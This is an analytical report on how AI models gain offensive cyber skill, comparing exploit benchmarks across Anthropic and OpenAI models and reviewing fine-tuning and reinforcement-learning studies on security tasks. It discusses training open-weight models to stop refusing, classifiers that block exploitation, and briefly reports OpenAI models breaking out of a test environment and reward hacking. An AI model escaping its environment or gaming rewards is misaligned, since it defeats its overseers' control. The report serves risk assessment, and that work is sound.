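One comparison tested models on programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs in widely used open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. Each model had one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, where inputs enter a program. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on five levels, from a basic crash to full control over what the program executes next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached the first level in 150 to 175 cases, the second in about 100 and the third only once.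 Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the lowest two levels and a handful at the next two. It also took full control of ten programs, all fully patched.

The improvement was much larger at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Mythos Preview caused between two and four times as many basic crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on whether the older model's first-level figure includes its second-level crashes. Mythos Preview also achieved ten full takeovers, while Opus 4.6 achieved none. Ten is only one in 700 runs, but an attacker can repeat runs, and the April tests included no hints about where the flaws were.

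The other comparison used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine and Mozilla fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In another 29 attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of a register, a small storage slot in the processor, which is a step towards controlling what the program executes. As in the earlier Firefox experiment, the browser's sandbox and some other defences were absent. Both models worked from the same flaws, so the results measure exploitation separately from discovery.

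Neither comparison identifies the cause of the improvement, because models from different generations can differ in size, data, training methods and much else. To find out what general training contributed, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without it, or at least with and without security tasks.

### What the claim leaves open

The word "explicitly" leaves room for training that involves security incidentally. A company could collect thousands of real bugs for its model to repair without having security in mind, and some of them would be vulnerabilities. Repairing code that writes past the end of a block of memory is a routine programming task, but it also gives the model practice in understanding a common kind of security flaw. Whether that counts as security training depends partly on how the training is labelled.

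Outsiders can't settle the matter by inspecting the training data. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, as undisclosed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's training data only as a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

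Mythos Preview's training data certainly included some security material. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore put more weight on zero-days, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. The zero-day results are good evidence that the model wasn't just repeating old solutions, but they don't show that it could have developed the exploits without having read about exploitation. The well-known techniques it used suggest that the reading helped. Anthropic's claim is more defensible if it means that better reasoning and programming let the model use security knowledge already in its training data.

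### Models trained without security tasks

Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. If so, the difference between the two models should come from other training. In a later version of the Firefox test, reported in the system card, each model made 250 attempts, five for each of 50 crash categories.

| Model | At least register control | Working exploit | Share of the first column that became working exploits |
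|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Opus 5 produced six times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8. Its lead in reaching register control was much smaller, so most of the improvement came from finishing attacks that the older model could only start. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 completed 99 exploits and Opus 4.8 completed two over the same number of runs. These results are the strongest public evidence for Anthropic's view, because exploitation improved greatly between two models that Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on security.

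The evidence still depends on Anthropic's own statements. Its announcement attributes Opus 5's improvement on cyber tasks to greater general ability without qualification, while the system card says only that the model's cyber skill "likely" comes from general improvements. If a model with strong security skills wrote some of the synthetic data, it could also have passed on useful habits through tasks unrelated to security. And although security tasks were left out, security text may have remained in the training material from the internet.

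General coding ability evidently doesn't determine exploitation ability by itself. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 surpassed every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, and came within 0.5 per cent of Claude Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, another coding test. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with added safeguards, so Opus 5 was about as good at programming as Mythos 5, at least on these tests. Yet it produced 131 working Firefox exploits to Mythos 5's 221. Security training could explain the difference, but so could a larger model, broader knowledge or some kind of reasoning that the coding tests don't measure.

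Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. The Firefox results can't show how well the models find flaws, because the test supplies the crashes and gives partial credit for a step in exploitation. A newer version of the OSS-Fuzz test is more relevant. Opus 5 caused at least a crash on 79.4 per cent of about 830 entry points, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5 and 38.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 took full control of four programs and Mythos 5 of 13. However, Anthropic chose entry points with inputs already known to cause crashes, and the two stronger models may have scored similarly because few findable crashes remained. The numbers of full takeovers are also small.

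General ability may carry over more completely to attacks on networks than to writing exploits, which requires different skills. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended company networks. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step attack, in eight of ten attempts. But it did worse than Mythos 5 on a set of multi-stage operations from Irregular, completing 33.7 per cent, compared with 47.0 per cent for Mythos 5 and 24.4 per cent for Opus 4.8.

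### Coding scores as a guide to attack skill

If exploitation follows from general ability, models that program better should usually attack better. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an undated product page, gives coding and security scores for three of the company's models. The coding scores come from the Fable version and the security scores from the Mythos version, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

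| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | CVE Rediscovery (known flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% | 61.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% | 76.3% | 89.6% |

The three models rank in the same order on all four tests. But two unrelated rankings of three models would match one time in six, and these models come from one company that may have been improving everything at once. The page also gives a CyScenarioBench score for an OpenAI model, but that model was tested on different tasks, so its score can't be added to the comparison.

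Evidence from a wider range of models is more mixed. *TOSSS* (2026) describes a test, based on real flaws, in which models choose between secure and vulnerable code. On C and C++ code, Mistral's small coding model, Codestral 2508, scored 0.680, while the company's larger general model, Mistral Large 2512, scored 0.480. Training on code seems to have helped in this case. Yet across all the models tested, those specialised in coding did not reliably do well. Many also improved when prompted to consider security, which suggests that their default answers did not reflect everything they had learned. Recognising safer code is very different from writing an exploit, so these results bear only indirectly on attack skill.

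Unreliable scores complicate larger comparisons. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight security tests and ten models, examines how much results depend on how researchers run and mark a test. One test, SecBench, has 47,910 questions according to its creators, but they have released only 3,000. The audit could use 661 of these, all multiple-choice questions in English. Many of the tests also measure knowledge, such as which official category a flaw belongs to. A model could score well on them without being able to exploit a flaw, so even a strong correlation with coding scores would not establish a link between coding skill and the ability to exploit flaws.

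Epoch AI avoids some of this problem by combining about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into an index. The Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol score far above the earlier trend on that index. General ability may have jumped too. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 places the model above the historical trend on the company's own index of general ability, by about as much as Mythos Preview was. Both abilities would jump together if Anthropic's explanation were correct, but they would also do so if developers had added security training to models that were improving anyway.

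GPT-5.5 provides similar evidence from a second company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. The Decoder goes further and says AISI regards cyber skill as a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding. This remains an interpretation, because AISI's tests measure how well a model attacks, not how it learned to. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had disclosed how much security material it used in training.

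### Attempts to separate the skills

The Decoder reports that Anthropic tried ways to selectively reduce certain cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, and that the model still became much better at coding. Anthropic released it shortly after announcing Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads Anthropic's system card as showing that the model was generally better than Opus 4.6 but about the same at cyber tasks. On this reading, the attempt kept attack skill roughly steady without obviously weakening programming.

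The experiment's effect is hard to judge without a version of Opus 4.7 that had the same training except for the attempted reduction. The model's low ExploitGym score is also inconclusive, because the model often stopped early and might show more skill with a harness that kept it working longer.

Anthropic says it left security tasks out of training for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but the models still improved at exploiting vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 had produced two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts. Opus 4.8 produced 22 in 250 attempts, and Opus 5 produced 131. Leaving out security tasks did not visibly harm programming ability. It at most slowed the growth of exploitation ability, and the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 gives only a rough estimate of how much.

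A developer could go further and filter security material out of the pre-training data, but it is hard to decide what to remove. If the developer removed only detailed exploit walkthroughs, the model could still learn how software fails from bug reports, patches and programming manuals, which it needs in order to write safe code. Filtering also removes knowledge more easily than reasoning ability, and a model that reasons well can use a document that someone gives it later.

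Unlearning attempts something similar after training. Developers train the model further to do badly on chosen material, and include other examples to try to preserve its other abilities. This seems easier for a distinct body of facts than for exploitation, which is largely debugging and keeping track of memory. A model could fail a test of recall and still work out an attack from the code. A convincing experiment would measure exploit development and ordinary programming before and after unlearning, then check whether a little further training restored the lost skill.

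Anthropic has mainly left the skill in the model and blocked its use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate systems that screen for dangerous requests. In ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Flagged requests usually go to Opus 4.8 instead, so defenders doing legitimate work lose access to the stronger model unless Anthropic grants them an exemption.

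With Opus 5, the company reduced that burden by allowing anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, because finding bugs is a core part of writing secure software. It continued to block exploit development and expected the classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. This policy is sensible if finding flaws is harder to separate from programming than exploiting them is, though it still helps attackers with the first stage of their work.

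## Fine-tuning on security material and worked solutions

If a developer leaves security tasks out of a model's training but publishes the weights, anyone can download the open-weight model and train it further on security material. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. In published experiments, this kind of fine-tuning has made small models much better at security puzzles and a large one much better at triggering known flaws. None of those experiments tested an exploit chain against real software.

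### What different materials can teach

Security text includes bug reports, manuals, research papers and write-ups (solutions that competitors publish after a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF). A model trained on it learns vocabulary and facts, such as the names of common flaws and the techniques people have used to exploit them. But a write-up mostly describes the approach that worked, so it offers little practice in recovering from failed attempts.

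Question-and-answer sets train a model to supply facts on request. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) started from trusted answers, such as where a program crashed or which function a patch changed, and had a language model write a question for each. This makes invented facts less likely in the training data. But answering questions doesn't require running anything, so it can't teach a model to use tools. Yang and colleagues also trained their model on two other kinds of task, and did not separately measure what the questions contributed.

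A trajectory is a record of a model solving a task, including its reasoning, its commands and the computer's responses. Training on trajectories can teach a model to use tools, interpret errors and continue after a failure. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models trained to repair vulnerabilities, a defensive task. Before training, one model with 12 billion parameters (weights) kept editing code without testing it. It tested an edit in only 20.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 82.7 per cent after training. Its success rate on the tasks where it tested an edit hardly changed, so it improved mainly because it tested in more tasks.

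A larger model with 31 billion parameters tested its edits in 92.7 per cent of tasks before training. Training raised its overall score from 58.0 to 72.7 per cent. About 10 of those 14.7 points came from better repairs and the rest from testing every time. Training on trajectories can therefore improve a model's repairs as well as its working habits, at least when the model already has those habits.

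### Learning from successful attempts

Most of these studies use rejection-sampling fine-tuning. A teacher model attempts each task several times, and a program discards the failed attempts. Researchers often keep only a few successes per task so that easy tasks don't dominate the training data. A second model, the student, then trains to reproduce the kept attempts step by step.

In the notation used earlier for GRPO, the student's training increases the sum of r_i × log π(o_i), where r_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Failed attempts have no effect, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. But the student can learn from tasks it never solves itself, because the attempts come from the teacher. The chance of getting at least one success from k attempts is the teacher's pass@k, so a teacher that solves a task one time in ten has a 47 per cent chance of solving it at least once in six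 attempts.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to CTFs in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They turned 658 puzzles from a public teaching archive into isolated environments where a model could run commands. Two open-weight teachers, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, produced 1,006 successful trajectories. The researchers kept at most two per puzzle, which left 486 trajectories from 274 puzzles. They used these to fine-tune three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

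Zhuo and colleagues also gave the teacher models write-ups as hints, with the flags removed, and deleted the hints from the transcripts before training. The hints produced more successes, but the student model imitates decisions without seeing the hint that prompted them, so it may partly learn to guess. The researchers checked a fifth of the transcripts by hand to make sure the teachers' reasoning did not repeat the hints.

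A side experiment gives some idea of what security text contributes. Across six models, adding write-ups to the prompt raised the average number of solved puzzles from 168 to 217, although only 150 of the 658 puzzles had a matching write-up. The average gain was about 8 percentage points in cryptography but only 4 in binary exploitation, the category closest to exploit development, where the player attacks a compiled program. Knowing how someone else solved a puzzle may help less there, or fewer of those puzzles may have had write-ups. The models read the write-ups while solving the puzzles, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have retained from training on them.

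### CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero

Shortly before CTF-Dojo, the same team tried to produce training data without working puzzles. Competitions often take their servers offline afterwards, but the write-ups remain. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,188 write-ups and had two copies of DeepSeek-V3 act out each solution. One copy played the competitor and was given only the puzzle. The other played the computer and invented plausible responses to each command. It had the write-up and the flag, and could offer a small hint when the competitor got stuck. The team kept attempts that recovered the right flag and passed several checks on format and consistency, which gave them 9,464 trajectories short enough to train on.

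Both studies used the same starting models and the same three tests. InterCode-CTF has puzzles for high-school students, NYU CTF Bench has puzzles from university competitions, and Cybench has puzzles from professional competitions. In the table, "8B" means 8 billion parameters, and the scores are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91 puzzles) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 |
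|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, starting model | 41.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| 8B with CTF-Dojo | 53.8 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 18.9 |
| 8B with Cyber-Zero | 64.8 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, starting model | 60.4 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 20.1 |
| 14B with CTF-Dojo | 71.4 | 5.7 | 17.5 | 25.7 |
| 14B with Cyber-Zero | 73.6 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, starting model | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| 32B with CTF-Dojo | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
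| 32B with Cyber-Zero | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |

CTF-Dojo raised the two smaller models' scores by 11 to 12 points on InterCode-CTF and by 5 points on Cybench. The 32B model gained 17.6 points on InterCode-CTF and 12.5 on Cybench, where it went from solving two puzzles to solving seven. Its Cybench gain looks large partly because it did unusually badly before training, when the smaller 14B model solved five puzzles.

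Cyber-Zero had the higher overall score at every model size, but CTF-Dojo used about a twentieth as many trajectories. At 32B, CTF-Dojo achieved 87 per cent of Cyber-Zero's gain and solved five fewer of the 323 puzzles. At 8B and 14B, it achieved about 60 per cent of that gain.

CTF-Dojo's smaller dataset may have been enough because later examples add less than earlier ones. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of trajectories, and one Cyber-Zero experiment comes close. It trained the 14B model on a tenth of the puzzles, or roughly 950 trajectories, and the model scored 58.2 per cent on InterCode-CTF, slightly below its score before fine-tuning. The same model scored 71.4 per cent after training on CTF-Dojo's 486 trajectories. This suggests that a trajectory from a real environment improves a model more than a simulated one, although the puzzles and teacher models also differed.

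Cyber-Zero's gains were smaller on the professional puzzles in Cybench. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that simulated trajectories may not capture the reasoning these puzzles require. The table gives little support for that explanation, because models trained on CTF-Dojo's real trajectories did no better on Cybench. Professional puzzles may be too hard for models of this size.

Fine-tuning seems to have helped the models solve new puzzles, as well as solve familiar ones more consistently. In a test with repeated attempts on NYU CTF Bench, the 14B model trained with Cyber-Zero had a pass@1 of 7.7 per cent and a pass@2 of 9.6 per cent. The starting model had 2.0 and 3.0 per cent, and was still behind after five attempts. If the starting model could solve the same puzzles but did so less often, more attempts should eventually have closed the gap, though five may be too few to tell.

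### How far the puzzle results reach

The models in both studies were small, and even the best solved fewer than one in seven of the university puzzles. Half of the 32 additional puzzles the 32B model solved after CTF-Dojo training were from the high-school test. The model's overall score was still below the 37.2 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Developers' own models were meanwhile improving much faster. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI's score on a different set of CTFs rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months in 2025.

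The training and test puzzles also come from similar sources. CTF-Dojo removed three puzzles that appeared in the tests, and Cyber-Zero excluded write-ups from the competitions that the tests cover. This should prevent direct copying, but competitions reuse ideas, so a model may still recognise a familiar type of puzzle. That is a real skill, but it is less useful against a browser, where nobody has planted a solution.

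A student model can outscore its teacher because it trains only on the teacher's successful solutions, and the teacher solves more with hints and several attempts than in one unaided attempt. DeepSeek-V3, the teacher, solved 30.3 per cent of the 323 puzzles, fewer than either of the 32B students, although it scored higher than both on Cybench. In the CyberForge study, the 31B model improved from 58.0 to 64.7 per cent by training on its own successful repairs.

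Tasks that the teacher never solves are a firmer limit, because they yield no training examples. CTF-Dojo obtained none from 384 of its 658 puzzles. If no available teacher can complete a particular kind of exploit chain, the model being trained has no solution to imitate unless a human expert records one.

Narrow training can also damage a small model. In the Cyber-Zero study, a 32B model that other researchers had fine-tuned to repair ordinary software solved 12.7 per cent of the puzzles, while the model they had started from solved 23.2 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that software engineering skill does not carry over to security, which would count against the view that attack skill grows out of general coding ability. But the 7B version solved no puzzles because it no longer followed instructions properly, so overtraining may explain the result better than a lack of transfer from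 programming to security.

### Larger models and negative results in 2026

The best published evidence on a stronger open-weight model comes from Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 (397 billion parameters) on tasks built from publicly known flaws in real software. They tested it on CyberGym, which gives a model a program's source code and a description of a flaw. The model must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one. Each model used the same harness and had an hour per task.

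| Model | Score on CyberGym |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, starting model | 29.6% |
| GLM 5.2, the teacher | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 51.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 after fine-tuning | 58.1% |

The score almost doubled, and the student scored well above its teacher. While collecting the trajectories, Yang and colleagues gave the teacher a written procedure for analysing vulnerabilities. The student never saw the procedure during the test but often followed it, so training on the output of a well-instructed model can build some of the instructions into the weights. The student also compiled programs with a memory-error detector 1,795 times across the test, compared with 155 for the starting model. The share of tasks on which it submitted five or more guesses fell from 10.4 to 2.0 per cent.

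Some of the improvement may come from overlap between training and testing. Yang and colleagues drew part of their training data from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which is also the main source of CyberGym's flaws. In describing how they built the training data, they don't mention removing CyberGym's tasks. Memorisation does not explain the change in working habits as easily, but the size of the gain will remain uncertain until someone repeats the test on flaws known to be new.

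CyberGym also tests only the early part of developing an attack. Triggering a flaw is the second of ExploitBench's five tiers, and most models tested on ExploitBench got no further than the third. The CyberFactory result therefore shows that fine-tuning can greatly improve a large model's ability to reproduce flaws, but not whether it helps the model build exploit primitives or escape sandboxes.

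In the CyberForge study, fine-tuning on only 220 trajectories lowered the 12B model's score on repair tasks from 8.7 to 3.6 per cent. The score rose to 12.1 per cent with 440 trajectories and 16.0 per cent with 880. Lbath and colleagues think that 220 trajectories were too few to teach the working method. After training with GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher, their smallest model solved 14 of the 150 tasks, but none of the nine it had solved before. The 31B model still solved 79 of its original 87. Fine-tuning a small model on a small dataset may therefore help less than the headline gains suggest.

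### Skill and willingness

Fine-tuning can also raise a model's score by making it refuse fewer tasks. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and many tests count a refusal as a failure. A model that attempts half the tasks and solves 40 per cent of those scores 20 per cent. If training made it attempt every task but taught it nothing about security, its score would double, assuming the refused tasks were no harder than the rest.

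Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same skill, but classifiers block most of Fable 5's attempts at exploitation. To measure what security training adds to skill, researchers would need to compare the specialised model with a starting model that refuses equally rarely. (OpenAI has studied further training of its open-weight model gpt-oss, using reinforcement learning on security tasks.)

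OpenAI's products for vetted defenders change both how skilled its models are at security work and how readily they help with it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access in the Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol has no system-level cyber guardrails, which are safeguards that operate outside the model.

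GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April 2026, was the first of the specialised models with public details. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that it refuses legitimate security work less often than GPT-5.4 and adds abilities such as analysing compiled programs without their source code. The article describes a model that is more skilled as well as more willing to help, but a list of new abilities doesn't show how much more skilled it is.

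OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.5-Cyber, on Sol. It tested the models internally on advanced requests, including requests to develop exploit chains, and published the results. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of the requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3 per cent and Sol 1.5 per cent, according to SecurityBrief UK. Sol completed only 2.0 per cent through Daybreak Blue, which suggests that most of Sol's refusals came from its own training and not from outside filters.

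Specialised training evidently made the model far more willing to help with attacks but did not improve every part of its work, so the sixty-fold increase in these numbers does not mean an equal increase in skill. The Next Web reports that, on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol through Daybreak Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber and used fewer tokens. The gap narrowed at 600 turns. Sol also did better at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed write-ups.

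OpenAI makes a stronger claim for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that it released to selected customers on 5 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model does better than Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". If that is right, the specialised training added skill, because the improvement on those tasks can't come from fewer refusals.

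Public scores suggest that the specialised training produces a modest gain. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym. Its starting model, Astra, scored 42.4 per cent without the specialised training, according to noze. If the conditions were the same, the training added about 6 points, some of which may reflect fewer refusals. The article also reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1 per cent, but it was built on a different model, so the specialised training may not explain the whole gap between the two. Changing the general model can make a large difference. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses real systems, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol, another general model, solved 34.

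OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. This shows what the model can do with OpenAI's researchers and computing budget, but measuring how much the specialised training contributed would require testing Astra on the same flaws. International Business Times reports that there has been little independent verification of the company's results.

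Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, requires a separate level of access for the configuration with the strongest cyber abilities. That configuration could be a more skilled model or the same model with fewer refusals, so its existence is not evidence that Google's security training works.

Even if GPT-6 Cyber is more skilled than Astra, worked solutions may not be the reason, because the model probably also learned from its own attempts. The Vanguard USA reports that the model's training included a simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, and that OpenAI tried to reduce "reward hacking", which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Reward hacking is a typical problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

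## Reinforcement learning on security tasks

Reinforcement learning is attractive for exploit chains because it needs no worked solutions, and complete examples of chains are scarce. In 2025, OpenAI used it to try to make its open-weight model gpt-oss as good at attacks as possible, but the model hardly improved. A 2026 study reports larger gains, though it measured only an early stage of an attack.

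### Why security suits this kind of training

*UI-Mate* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers through the screen, lists three things a task needs before a model can train on it: a fixed starting state, a reachable finished state, and a check that fails on the first and passes on the second. Many security tasks meet these conditions. In a CTF, the verifier only has to compare the model's answer with the flag. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that in Cybench this comparison ignores case and the model may submit up to three answers. For exploits, the verifier runs the model's submission against the vulnerable program. ExploitBench's verifier runs each submission 12 times, which typically takes a few seconds at most, according to Lee and Brumley.

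A program can also generate new puzzles whose answers it already knows. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on cryptography puzzles generated this way. The model improved on unseen puzzles of the same kind and on a separate collection that included other kinds. The researchers attribute the gains to better tool use and better step-by-step reasoning.

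Training takes thousands of attempts, and many of them damage the target, so the target has to return to its starting state each time. For a single program, this means starting a fresh copy. In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CTFs, resetting the puzzle before every attempt.

Nobody can reset a live network this way. A few wrong passwords may lock an account, a crashed server may stay down, and a defender who notices one attempt may close the route it used. These changes also distort training with GRPO, the method described earlier, because it compares the rewards of different attempts at the same task. If the first attempt locks an account, the second faces a harder task, and the difference in their rewards partly reflects which came first.

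Researchers therefore train models on copies and simulations of networks. Copying a network of dozens of machines takes longer than restarting one program, and simulations seldom penalise a model for being detected. If a model can try wrong passwords without penalty, training does not teach it to be cautious. This may help explain why Irregular found much less improvement in evasion than in exploitation between two OpenAI models, although OpenAI has published few details of how it trained them.

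### Sparse rewards and intermediate checks

If the verifier checks only the end of a long chain, nearly every attempt gets no reward, a problem researchers call sparse reward. If a model completes each of four steps 30 per cent of the time, it completes the whole chain in 0.8 per cent of attempts, and only about 6 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain a success. The other 94 per cent of groups provide no training signal, even if some attempts got most of the way. If a second check rewards the first step, about 94 per cent of groups will contain both passes and failures at that step, and the model can start improving there.

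Intermediate checks also help show which part of an attempt was useful, whereas a single reward at the end gives every part the same credit. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that training on long tasks can stall or collapse when rewards are sparse and hard to verify. ExploitBench's 16 capabilities could serve as intermediate checks for exploit development. They would guide a model as far as the hardest step, but the model would still have to complete that step occasionally before training could make it do so reliably.

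Partial credit helped in a small experiment outside security. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for training a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The all-or-nothing reward did worst in every comparison at equal training length, even when the model was scored by how often its answers were exactly right.

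But partial credit can teach a model the wrong behavior. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) warn in *Soft-SVeRL* that it may reward incomplete answers. Kong and colleagues gave their model a small reward for each valid command that ran successfully and a larger one for finding the flag. A long enough series of harmless commands could therefore earn as much as finding the flag.

*Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of this kind in security. It uses CyberGym tasks, which involve triggering known flaws. The researchers found a pass-or-fail reward too sparse, so they replaced it with a scale of milestones, from finding the relevant code, through causing the wrong crash, to triggering the intended flaw.

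Complete attempts are long and expensive, so Du and colleagues trained only a "planner", an open-weight Qwen model that writes a short plan of where to look and what to try. A second model, which they did not train, carried out the plan. They trained the planner on 260 tasks and tested it on another 200, with up to eight attempts per task and feedback between attempts.

| Model carrying out the plans | Solved with untrained planner | Solved with trained planner |
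|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5% | 84.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 58.5% | 71.0% |

The planner was trained only with GPT-5.4 mini, so the gains with the other two models suggest that it learned something general about investigating flaws. It is less clear how much of this came from reinforcement learning, because Du and colleagues first fine-tuned the planner on plans from other agents' attempts, and the table doesn't separate the effects of the two stages. The training and test tasks also probably share some projects, because CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from only 188 projects.

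Another study does separate the training stages, though on much easier tasks that involve no attacks. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a small security model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after subsequent reinforcement learning. Its score rose by 5.8 percentage points on identifying the type of weakness behind a known flaw, and by 9.7 points on recognising attack techniques in written descriptions. The training also included mathematics and following instructions, so the security tasks may not account for all of the improvement.

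### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it through further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could collect security tasks to train the model on, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role themselves and trained the larger version of gpt-oss with the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI used for its own reasoning models.

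The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles from high-school, university and uncategorised competitions. The puzzles covered cryptography, attacks on compiled programs and web applications, and several other fields. The model worked in a terminal with common security tools and could browse the web, but they blocked sites that contained solutions. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a set of professional puzzles for the final test.

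Wallace and colleagues also tested the model on five small cyber ranges that it had not trained on. Four were easy. In one of these, for example, the model had to gain greater privileges in a small network by exploiting a configuration mistake. The fifth was of medium difficulty and was an online shop in which the model had to exploit several weaknesses and move between machines. The researchers expected a security professional to be able to complete all five.

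| Test | Effect of the training | Comparison with OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | Slight gain, within the margin of error | gpt-oss scored lower before and after training |
| Five cyber ranges, without hints | None: 0% before and after | o3 also scored 0% |

Wallace and colleagues also trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, but this did not affect the cyber results because the original model never refused any of the cyber tests. The small gain therefore measures skill more directly than the results for OpenAI's specialised cyber models, which reflect both skill and willingness to comply.

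Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model, a precursor to o3, did not help. In the harness experiment, gpt-oss proposed several possible actions at each step and then chose one, which helped only slightly. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points.

More attempts would help, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues fitted the model's scores to a variation of the usual formula,

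pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. They think that many may be feasible on a private copy of open-source code, but probably not for an attacker hiding on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses. The model misjudged how long commands would take, misused tools, gave up on promising approaches and sometimes guessed an answer instead of continuing. The trained model did not browse at all in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing turned up useful information in only 4 per cent. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred security puzzles added little.

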